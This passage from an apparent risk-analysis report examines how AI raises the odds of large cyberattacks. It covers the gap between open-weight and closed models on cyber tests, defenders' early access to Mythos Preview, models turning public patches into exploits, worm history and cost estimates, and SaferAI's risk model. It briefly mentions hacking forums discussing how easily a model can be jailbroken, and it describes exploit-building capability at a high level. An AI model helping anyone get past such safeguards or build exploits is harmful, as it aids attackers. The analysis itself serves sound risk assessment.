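Attackers also need time to adopt a model after its release, but that delay can be short. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that in the month GLM-5.2, the previous version, came out, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. These discussions don't show that anyone used the model in an attack, but they suggest that criminals hear the news almost at once.

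### The open-weight lag

Open-weight release is the route that developers of closed models can do least about, so researchers have tried to measure how far behind open models are. They find the closed model that an open model matches on a test and count the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate, which uses the group's index of cyber capability. Most recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap was broadly unchanged.

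| Estimate | Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Single-skill tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Single-skill tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI's cyber index | The closed frontier at the time | 6–7 months |
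| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Three newer cyber ranges | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

Epoch AI's figure is at the top of AISI's July range, so the two don't directly contradict each other. They could differ just because they compare different models on different tests. GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on short tasks and nearly 7 on a simulated network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

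Measuring the lag in months also produces jumps that have little to do with the open models. Mythos Preview was far ahead of anything released before April 2026. An open model released in late August that just matched it would be about 4 months behind. If the open model fell slightly short, its nearest match would be a closed model from around February, and it would be 6 months behind. GLM-5.3 may be such a case. Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months matches it to a time before Mythos Preview, while Fasano and colleagues count it among the models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's.

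The lag can disappear on narrow tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that a month earlier, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had scored 32.2 percent overall in a government assessment in which the top US models averaged 76.2 percent. A single benchmark could therefore be used to argue either that open models have caught up or that they are far behind.

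Developers can also change the lag. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the model kept most of the improvement, and AISI still found it comparable to Mythos 5.

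By the time a capability becomes freely available, it may also be much cheaper. At list prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker with many targets could run it about seventy times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

### How much access to assume in an estimate

Attackers will probably obtain the tested capability in time if an estimate covers a year or more, but most probably won't within the next few weeks unless they can get past a closed model's safeguards. In the first half of 2027, an open model should match the Astra models that solved Zero Energy, if open models still trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. AISI warned in July that past lags don't show whether open models would repeat the big jumps of spring 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since repeated much of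 that progress, although neither it nor Mythos 5 could finish AISI's hardest range.

The date when attackers get the capability affects the probability of a large attack in that calendar year. The earlier example used invented rates of 0.2 large attacks a year without the capability and 0.6 with it. If attackers get the capability at the end of May, the average rate for the year is 0.2 × 5/12 + 0.6 × 7/12, or 0.43. The chance of at least one large attack is then 35 percent, compared with the earlier figures of 18 percent without the capability and 45 percent with it all year.

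The lag doesn't measure how dangerous the available models are. It could stay at five months while open models progressed from solving puzzles to breaking into hardened networks. AISI makes the same distinction in its December results, where the lag held steady but openly available models became more capable.

### Project Glasswing

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and Anthropic tried to use it that way. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and gave access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the project's dozens of members. According to Epoch AI's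 *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the project was worth more than $100 million.

Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla's figures for the Firefox browser are more informative because they count flaws that were fixed, not just found. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, against roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. The April total is about fourteen times the monthly average for those 14 months.

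Mythos Preview was probably not the only cause of the change at Mozilla. In February, before the project began, the older Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Anthropic reported that Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change both to better models and to Mozilla's improved methods of steering them, running them at scale and filtering out false alarms. A software maker without engineers to build such a system might get much less from the same model.

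How long the head start lasted depends on the attackers. Fasano and colleagues consider it over, because GLM-5.3 and similar models "have now arrived". GLM-5.3's weights were released between four and five months after April, which is close to the four-month head start that Halstead and Righetti asked forecasters about. By Epoch AI's index, the head start would have lasted longer. It was much shorter for attackers who could get past OpenAI's safeguards, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 the same spring and it performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

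The dispute over restricting Mythos still mattered in June 2026, when *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open models had already made it pointless. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open model for hacking when it came out, to be significantly less capable than the best closed US models. A head start for defenders also keeps some of its value after it ends, because the flaws they fixed in the meantime stay fixed.

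### From a published fix to a protected computer

After someone finds a flaw, the software maker has to confirm it, write a fix and release an update, which users then have to install. Once the fix is public, it can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. The period between a fix becoming public and users receiving it is called the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 Windows kernel patches without the source code.

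Within months, an open model could do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing to produce, and the fastest took 12 hours.

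The $1,000 understates what a newcomer would pay, because the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including experiments and a realistic test environment. They spent around the same on Google's Chrome and failed to break it. They say this failure isn't strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

Both browsers now ship updates weekly, which is faster than most software. Suppose fixes become public at random times and all go out in the next weekly update. An attacker who needs 12 hours to build an exploit would finish before the update for 93 percent of fixes, and would have about three days on average to use it. Daily updates would cut that average to about three hours. Real release schedules are less regular, and some fixes wait longer than a week, but the example shows why Ament and colleagues want software makers to shorten the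 gap or keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

Browsers are also easy to patch because they mostly update themselves. Hospitals and factories may have to test an update first or wait for a convenient time to shut equipment down, and some old devices never get updates. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that in December 2026, after the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Many organisations won't manage that. WannaCry spread around the world in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

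### Whether defenders gain more

There is a decent argument that AI will favour defenders in the end. Software makers have the source code, can check it before release and don't need to hide what they are doing. They can also get the best models first, without cyber safeguards. A single fix protects every user who installs it, while each attacker has to find a flaw that nobody has fixed. If models can find nearly every serious flaw before a program ships, attackers with the same models will have little left to find.

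However, defenders must literally fix nearly every flaw. Suppose a program contains 20 flaws that an attacker's model could find, and defenders have an independent 90 percent chance of fixing each one. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. If defenders have a 99 percent chance of fixing each flaw, it is still 18 percent. Attackers often need to exploit several flaws in a row, which helps defenders. Epoch AI's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions all needed the same additional, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's protections. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, making later attacks of this kind harder.

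Who gets the models also matters. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers rather than to the customers of a few closed-model companies. This is a fair criticism of Glasswing, whose best-known members could already afford large security teams. Critics of open release reply that safeguards are harder to enforce once anyone can download and alter a model. Both points are correct. An open release helps small security teams and small criminal groups on the same day, but the criminals can act immediately, while the security teams have to get their repairs installed.

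Capability tests are little help in judging whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes capture-the-flag puzzles that novices found very hard in 2025, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of the time. With current AI agents, people without any security expertise can solve them all. RAND also notes that such tests leave out how AI helps defenders. Mozilla's bug counts cover defenders' work, but they show only how many flaws were removed, not how many attacks this prevented. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders.

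The premise that defenders won't offset the attackers' gain looks doubtful for widely used software that has a well-funded maintainer and automatic updates, where defenders have made real progress. The premise probably holds for at least the next year or two for systems that people patch slowly or not at all, because AI speeds up writing an exploit far more than it speeds up installing an update in a hospital. If enough of these neglected systems run the same software, attackers can carry out a large-scale attack without defeating the best-defended systems.

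## How often large-scale cyberattacks happened before AI

The rate of cyberattacks costing $10 billion or more before AI is hard to estimate because there are few candidates to count and researchers disagree about what most of them cost. It is also unclear which ones resemble the attacks AI might make possible. The main precedents are WannaCry and NotPetya, which struck within seven weeks of each other in 2017.

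### WannaCry and NotPetya

Both were worms, programs that copy themselves between computers without the attacker having to break into each one. They used exploits that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed for spying. The best known, EternalBlue, worked against versions of Windows that ran on about 400 million computers. It gave the attacker full control of a computer without the victim clicking anything. Halstead and Righetti cite press reports that NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit.

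A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole these tools and published them in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix. North Korea launched WannaCry on 12 May, and Russia launched NotPetya on 27 June.

The WannaCry worm encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours. Each copy checked a web address before encrypting anything and stopped if a page existed there, so a security researcher ended most of the damage by registering the address. The attackers' accounts received only about $250,000.

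The NotPetya attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80 percent of Ukrainian firms used. The worm spread within networks but not between them, so it hit only organisations that used the program. These included foreign companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping company Maersk, which nearly lost all its data. One of its servers, in Ghana, escaped because a power cut had taken it offline.

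### What the two attacks cost

Halstead and Righetti found only one study of NotPetya's cost that explains its method, published by Crosignani and colleagues in 2023. Eight companies had reported direct losses totaling $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues compared those companies' customers with similar firms that had no link to a victim, and estimated that the customers lost a further $7.3 billion in profits. The total is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars.

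That total could be too high, because competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, even though about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti also scaled up a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5 percent of the country's GDP, which gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. They trust this figure less and settle on roughly $10 billion.

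WannaCry's cost is even less certain. If each infection had cost as much as one of NotPetya's, the total would be about $4 billion. Halstead and Righetti treat this as an upper bound, since WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Scaling up from losses in England's health service gives about $1 billion, but this relies on highly subjective assumptions. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* cites around $8 billion. All three estimates are below a $10 billion cut-off.

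### How much worse they could have been

WannaCry infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours when the researcher stopped the attack. At that pace, it would have reached about 8 million computers six hours later and, if damage had grown in proportion, caused $66 billion in damage. Within 13 hours of when it was stopped, it could have infected every vulnerable computer, if none had received the fix, at a cost of $3.9 trillion.

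Halstead and Righetti don't believe the largest figures. A worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect and defenders disconnect their networks. Damage also grows more slowly than infections. A company may have to shut down when a tenth of its computers fail, so losing the rest does less further damage.

For a more realistic ceiling, the paper uses scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's. Insurers build such scenarios because they need loss figures for events that have never happened. In the three Bashe scenarios, which Lloyd's published in 2019, a worm arrives by email and encrypts files. Lloyd's estimated what share of companies in each sector would fall victim and how many of their computers the worm would reach. It then added clean-up costs of $350 per device, lost revenue and ransoms, and multiplied the result to account for disruption to trading partners. Across the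 scenarios, the worm infects 250,000 to 613,000 companies and causes losses of $85 billion to $193 billion.

Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have caused around $100 billion in damage. Defences have improved since then, so they treat $150 billion as a rough upper bound for an attack today.

A scenario gives the size of a loss, but how often it would happen has to be estimated separately. Lloyd's calls the Bashe scenarios unlikely but plausible, which could mean one chance in twenty or one in a thousand. Other scenarios are far from anything on record. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, finds it hard to give much credibility to two other Lloyd's studies, one of a $3.5 trillion attack on the financial system and one of a blackout in the north-eastern United States costing $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. According to *Threat Modeling*,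 a page from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a catastrophic attack on the US grid would cause about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded grid attack.

Near misses are evidence about the rate. Someone who thinks WannaCry had an even chance of passing the $10 billion cut-off could count it as half an event. By the same reasoning, NotPetya could count as less than one event, because much of its damage outside Ukraine was probably accidental, and with slightly different luck the total might have stayed under the cut-off.

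### Worm attacks from 1998 to 2023

Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent, also compiled the list of past attacks that Halstead and Righetti use. It includes attacks that hit a significant number of companies and had a publicly reported cost of more than $800 million. Seventeen of the attacks were worms.

| Period | Individual hackers, known or suspected | Organised groups | States | Unknown | Total |
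|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| 2005–2008 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2009–2016 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2018–2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only four of the seventeen attacks damaged data directly: ILOVEYOU, SirCam, WannaCry and NotPetya. Most of the others clogged networks with traffic or took over computers to send spam and overload websites. Some of the people behind them apparently wanted to cause disruption or show off their skill, not make money.

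Halstead and Righetti think the decline is real, because worms became much harder to build. Most early worms spread by email, and filters now catch nearly all such messages. When Microsoft turned on updates by default in Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 percent. Halstead and Righetti cite a study that found ILOVEYOU took about two weeks of one person's work, while they think WannaCry and NotPetya each needed at least a year of work by someone with state-level skills.

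The rate therefore hasn't been constant, and an average over the whole period doesn't describe either the early years or the later ones. The years since 2009 are the better guide if defences stay as they are and individuals can't build such worms. If AI gave individuals that ability again, the early years would become relevant because they show that many people were willing to release worms when they could, though they are a poor guide to what those worms would cost today.

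### Damage figures for the older attacks

The early worms also have the highest estimated costs. The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, in which Johansmeyer presented an earlier version of the list, includes 21 events with a combined cost of $310.4 billion, about 93 percent of it from 1998 to 2008. It lists SoBig (2003) at $65.2 billion and MyDoom (2004) at $66.6 billion, so each would have cost more than six times as much as NotPetya.

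Halstead and Righetti think these figures are large overestimates, and Johansmeyer warns that the sources are poor. Most sources give no method, and many repeat older figures. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. The author of the Melissa worm admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million in damage, while one of the sources for the list puts it above $1 billion. In a 2026 paper, Johansmeyer treats an $80 million estimate from the FBI as the outlier.

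Many of the largest early figures came from one security company, Mi2g, which used a secret model and could attract customers with alarming numbers. Its figures imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of US organisations found a 1.6-fold increase over the same years. If Mi2g's 1999 figure is right and damage grew as the survey suggests, major attacks in 2003 cost about $4 billion, not the $120 billion Mi2g estimated. Halstead and Righetti wouldn't be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

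SoBig and MyDoom would both fall below $10 billion if they cost a tenth of the listed amounts. Johansmeyer reports that using NotPetya's cost as the cut-off would exclude 14 of the 24 events now on the list, which leaves ten at least as costly. If Halstead and Righetti are right about the older figures, NotPetya is the only clear case.

### From a count to a yearly probability

One $10 billion attack in the 26 years from 1998 to 2023 is a rate of about 0.038 a year, which gives a yearly chance of just under 4 percent.

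A single attack in 26 years is compatible with very different rates. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.002 to 0.18 attacks a year, equivalent to yearly probabilities of about 0.2 to 17 percent. There would have been only a 5 percent chance of seeing any attacks in the 26 years at the lower rate, and only a 5 percent chance of seeing no more than one at the upper rate.

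| What counts | Events | Years | Chance per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion attacks: NotPetya only | 1 | 26 | 4% | 0.2–17% |
| $10 billion attacks: NotPetya and SoBig | 2 | 26 | 7% | 1.4–22% |
| Attacks at least as costly as NotPetya, by Johansmeyer's figures | 10 | 28 | 30% | 18–45% |
| $1 billion data-damaging worms since 2009 | 2 | 17 | 11% | 2–31% |

Adding SoBig, whose cost may have reached $10 billion, nearly doubles the estimate. Accepting all of Johansmeyer's figures raises it to 30 percent, with an interval entirely above the one for NotPetya alone. The choice of damage figures can therefore matter more than the statistical uncertainty shown by the intervals, which don't account for possible errors in the damage figures.

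Halstead and Righetti put the yearly probability of a worm causing at least $1 billion in damage at around 13 percent, slightly above the table's figure. They also count WannaCry and NotPetya as separate events, although both depended on the same leak. Counting them as one event would roughly halve the rate.

Tripling the rate of $10 billion attacks, which is roughly the effect that forecasters in Halstead and Righetti's survey expected from one specified AI capability, would raise the yearly chance from 4 to 11 percent. But 11 percent is well inside the original interval, so the true chance may have been that high before AI had any effect. Tripling the rates at the ends of the interval gives yearly chances of 0.6 and 42 percent.

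The next few years of data probably wouldn't be enough to tell whether the rate of $10 billion attacks had tripled. The chance of five years without such an attack is 83 percent at the original rate and 56 percent at the tripled rate.

### Which attacks belong in the count

Counting only worms omits other attacks that reach many victims. War on the Rocks reports that Johansmeyer added four recent events to the list: MOVEit, CDK, Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike. Together they cost $8–10 billion. The first three were attacks in 2023 and 2024 on widely used software or service providers. The fourth was a faulty software update, which an insurer would count as a catastrophe even though it wasn't an attack.

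MOVEit's cost is also disputed. Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, published in The Loop, puts it at about $1 billion, based on private conversations with insurance executives. If all three attacks reached $1 billion, then together with the two worms there have been at least five attacks of that size since 2009. That gives a yearly chance of about 25 percent, more than twice the figure for worms alone.

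A costly attack doesn't always have many victims. Surnow notes in *Who Pays?* that North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The theft exceeds the $1 billion threshold in California's law, but it had a single direct victim, so Johansmeyer's criteria would exclude it.

Insurers use the word "catastrophe" for any widespread event with a significant effect on their market. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) points out that the United States has about 70 property catastrophes a year, most of them fairly small. The frequency of cyber catastrophes in this sense is therefore weak evidence of how often $10 billion attacks happen.

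Smaller incidents are much more common than large-scale attacks. The 100 largest incidents in a five-year period had reported losses of $18 billion, or $180 million each on average, according to the Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020). Extrapolating from smaller incidents to large-scale attacks requires an assumption about how quickly attacks become rarer as they become more costly. Suppose that attacks costing at least $1 billion happen 0.3 times a year. Attacks costing at least $10 billion would then happen 0.06 times a year if they are five times rarer, or 0.015 times a year if they are twenty times rarer. Only data on the largest attacks could show which ratio is right, and too few of those attacks have happened.

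### The steady cost of ordinary cybercrime

Most cybercrime losses come from crimes that are not catastrophic. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 estimates of annual worldwide losses, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. One estimate from the top of the range is $10.5 trillion for 2025, which *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) attributes to the research company Cybersecurity Ventures.

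Lukosiute and colleagues built their own estimate from three sources. A British government survey of businesses, scaled up to the whole world, gives about $200 billion a year in direct losses and the cost of responding to attacks. A US survey of individuals, scaled up the same way, gives another $200 billion, including online fraud. Spending on defence adds about $100 billion. The total is $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

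Surveys of victims are a better basis for the estimate than police complaints, since many victims never report the crime. But scaling up from two rich countries is crude, and the estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and business lost while systems are down.

Ordinary cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, roughly fifty times as much as NotPetya did. If AI increased that cost by 2 percent, the extra $10 billion would equal another NotPetya every year, and a 20 percent increase would equal a worst-case worm. AI could therefore do as much economic harm as a catastrophic attack without any single attack passing the cut-off for a large one, and that harm would not be counted in a forecast of large attacks. Lukosiute and colleagues say the data are too poor to show such increases directly.

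### Whether the starting rate is known

It is reasonable to assume that we roughly know the pre-AI rate of attacks that cost about $1 billion and hit many organisations. Several have happened since 2009, and most defensible ways of counting them give a yearly chance between 10 and 30 percent.

The best single estimate of the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack before AI is about 4 percent, but the record is compatible with anything from 1 to 15 percent. The estimate is not much higher because it gives little weight to early losses reported by unreliable sources. Forecasts that apply a multiplier to this rate should use the whole range, not just 4 percent.

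## Risk models that convert benchmark scores into attack rates and losses

Capability tests produce scores, and the historical record gives a rough starting rate of attacks, but neither shows how much a higher score should raise that rate. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published one of the first systematic attempts to estimate this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and the cyber paper by Murray and colleagues applies it to nine kinds of attack. The hope is that a regulator could eventually say how much annual damage to expect from a model with a given benchmark score, much as aviation authorities set a maximum rate for catastrophic failures.

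The method has six steps. The researchers define attack scenarios, split each into factors, estimate those factors for a world without AI, choose benchmarks that bear on them, ask experts how each factor would change as the benchmark score rises, and combine the answers into an annual loss:

expected annual loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per successful attack

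This differs from the basic chain from attackers to attacks in two ways. "Actors" are groups already carrying out this kind of attack, so there is no separate term for willingness. An attack "succeeds" if it works against its one victim, however small the damage, and the last factor converts successes into dollars.

### Nine scenarios

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack, which gives 560 possible combinations. Murray and colleagues discarded near-duplicates, combinations in which they expected AI to make little difference, and unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

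| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Small and medium-sized businesses |
| Individual professional | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords | Clinics, law firms, schools |
| Individual professional | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and medium-sized businesses |
| Criminal group | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, shops, telecoms companies |
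| Criminal group | Ransomware | Small company |
| Criminal group | Ransomware | Large company |
| Leading cyber state | Power cut | Regional electricity utility |
| Leading cyber state | Power cut | Utility serving several US states |
| Most capable states | Espionage | Aerospace and weapons contractor |

The two ransomware scenarios differ mainly in victim size, as do the two power-cut scenarios, so comparing the scenarios within each pair can show whether AI helps attackers take on bigger targets.

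To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divide each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. It lists 14 "tactics", which are goals such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights or moving to other machines. Each scenario includes only the tactics that must succeed for the attack to work. The small-company ransomware scenario leaves out persistence (keeping access over a long period), because a fast attack doesn't need it. It also leaves out evading defences, because the experts already allow for detection when they estimate the other stages.

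An attack succeeds only if every remaining stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the stages' chances. If an attacker can try two methods for a stage, with chances p₁ and p₂ of working, and the methods fail independently, the chance of completing the stage is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Two methods that work 50 and 40 percent of the time would together give 70 percent.

### The ransomware baseline

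Murray and colleagues publish their full working for ransomware against small companies. The attackers are groups of about ten people who rent their ransomware from a bigger gang. They get in through a known, unpatched flaw, steal data, encrypt files and demand payment. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10–50 million.

Nobody publishes a count of such groups, so the researchers start from a guess of 700 ransomware affiliates worldwide. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person groups, 40 percent of the groups attack companies this size, 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29 percent of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine groups, which they round to 10, with a 90 percent range from 1 to 40. The assumed share that both steal and encrypt data is especially doubtful. Other sources the paper cites found data theft in 83 to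 96 percent of ransomware cases, and a share of 90 percent would have given 21 groups.

The estimated number of attempts is no more reliable. The researchers estimated 150 attacks a year from how much work ten people can do, 350 from the historical record, and 400 from the income a group needs to keep going, then settled on 200. The historical estimate treats the three to six successful attacks a year recorded per affiliate as if they were per person, although elsewhere the model counts a ten-person group as one affiliate. If the records are per group, the historical estimate falls to about 35, which is below the model's lower bound of 75.

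The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the success probabilities of nine stages. Their most likely values range from 50 to 90 percent, which gives an overall chance of 6.4 percent. The stage most likely to fail is getting malicious code to run on the victim's machines, which succeeds 50 percent of the time. An AI that made this stage certain to succeed would double the number of successful attacks, while doing the same for a stage that already succeeds 90 percent of the time would increase the number by only about 11 percent.

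Recovering from a successful attack costs the victim about $650,000. About 30 percent of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so ransoms add an average of $165,000 per successful attack. The expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.815 million, or about $104 million a year. The paper gives $102 million because it rounds the loss per attack to $0.8 million.

Murray and colleagues check the ransom part of the modelled loss against outside data. If the estimated 3,000 people in the business all earned as much as the members of these groups, total ransoms would be about $600 million a year. The analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The two figures are reasonably close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled loss, and the paper does not check the recovery costs against outside data.

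In the methodology paper, the researchers also tested whether expert review catches mistakes. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. The test used only one reviewer, and he might not have noticed smaller errors.

### From a solved task to a changed probability

SaferAI considered 24 cyber benchmarks and kept two that current models were still far from completing, that other researchers trusted, and whose tasks could be ranked by difficulty. Cybench, the collection of capture-the-flag puzzles, already includes a measure of difficulty, the time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks and asked a security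 expert to check part of the ranking.

The researchers then ask experts to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds with an AI's help. For example, they ask how likely a ransomware group is to get into a victim's network if it has full use of an AI and a given task is the hardest that the AI can solve more than nine times out of ten. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve, which the researchers can use to estimate the probability for a model at any level. No data link solving a benchmark task to breaking into a company, so the curve rests entirely on the experts' judgement.

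Placing a model on the scale requires another approximation, because models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench agent the researchers knew of had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. They added up these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks, starting with the easiest, they could include before the sum of the ranks exceeded 113. The first 14 ranks sum to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved only two of those 14, with three tries allowed at each task.

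Each factor depends on one of the two benchmarks, and some of the pairings are weak. The chance of moving between machines depends on Cybench, which has only a few tasks involving more than one server. Ransom size also depends on Cybench, because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles and ransomware uses encryption, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it probably has little to do with either benchmark.

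### Human experts and simulated ones

The human estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts give numbers, discuss them and then revise them. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The ransomware scenario has ten factors that AI might change, and each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each factor at each of five levels of capability. The experts then met online for a discussion led by people with a strong forecasting record, and afterwards made a second set of estimates.

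Much of the discussion was about whether a lack of technical skill is what holds attackers back. Some experts thought AI would bring in few new groups, because the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate is getting a gang to accept you. LockBit, once the largest gang, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from applicants. Others thought newcomers could work without a gang by reusing old ransomware code, though victims may be less willing to pay a group they have never heard of.

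The experts also disagreed about the number of attacks. AI can automate finding flaws and writing exploits, which are the slowest parts of the work, but a group that attacks much more often may attract police attention. The benchmarks can't settle either question, because both are about how criminals behave.

One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI used the human panel only for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, it simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. It collected only one round of estimates because a second did not noticeably improve them, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

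The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The simulated probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying the factors compounds these gaps. If two factors are each 70 percent lower, their product is 91 percent lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimated increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

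The simulated experts agree with each other more than the human experts do, but that doesn't make their estimates more reliable, because one language model gave all five answers by playing five roles. Some of their estimates were also inconsistent, with less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the question stated that it could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability. No one has outcome data that would show which group is closer to the truth, so the eight scenarios without a human panel deserve less trust than the ninth.

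### Combining the estimates

Multiplying the most likely values at each capability level is the simplest way to see AI's effect in the ransomware scenario. The baseline values below are SaferAI's own, and the other two columns use estimates from its simulated experts. The researchers did not ask the simulated experts about four stages that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time without AI, so the table keeps those at their baseline values.

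| Factor | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
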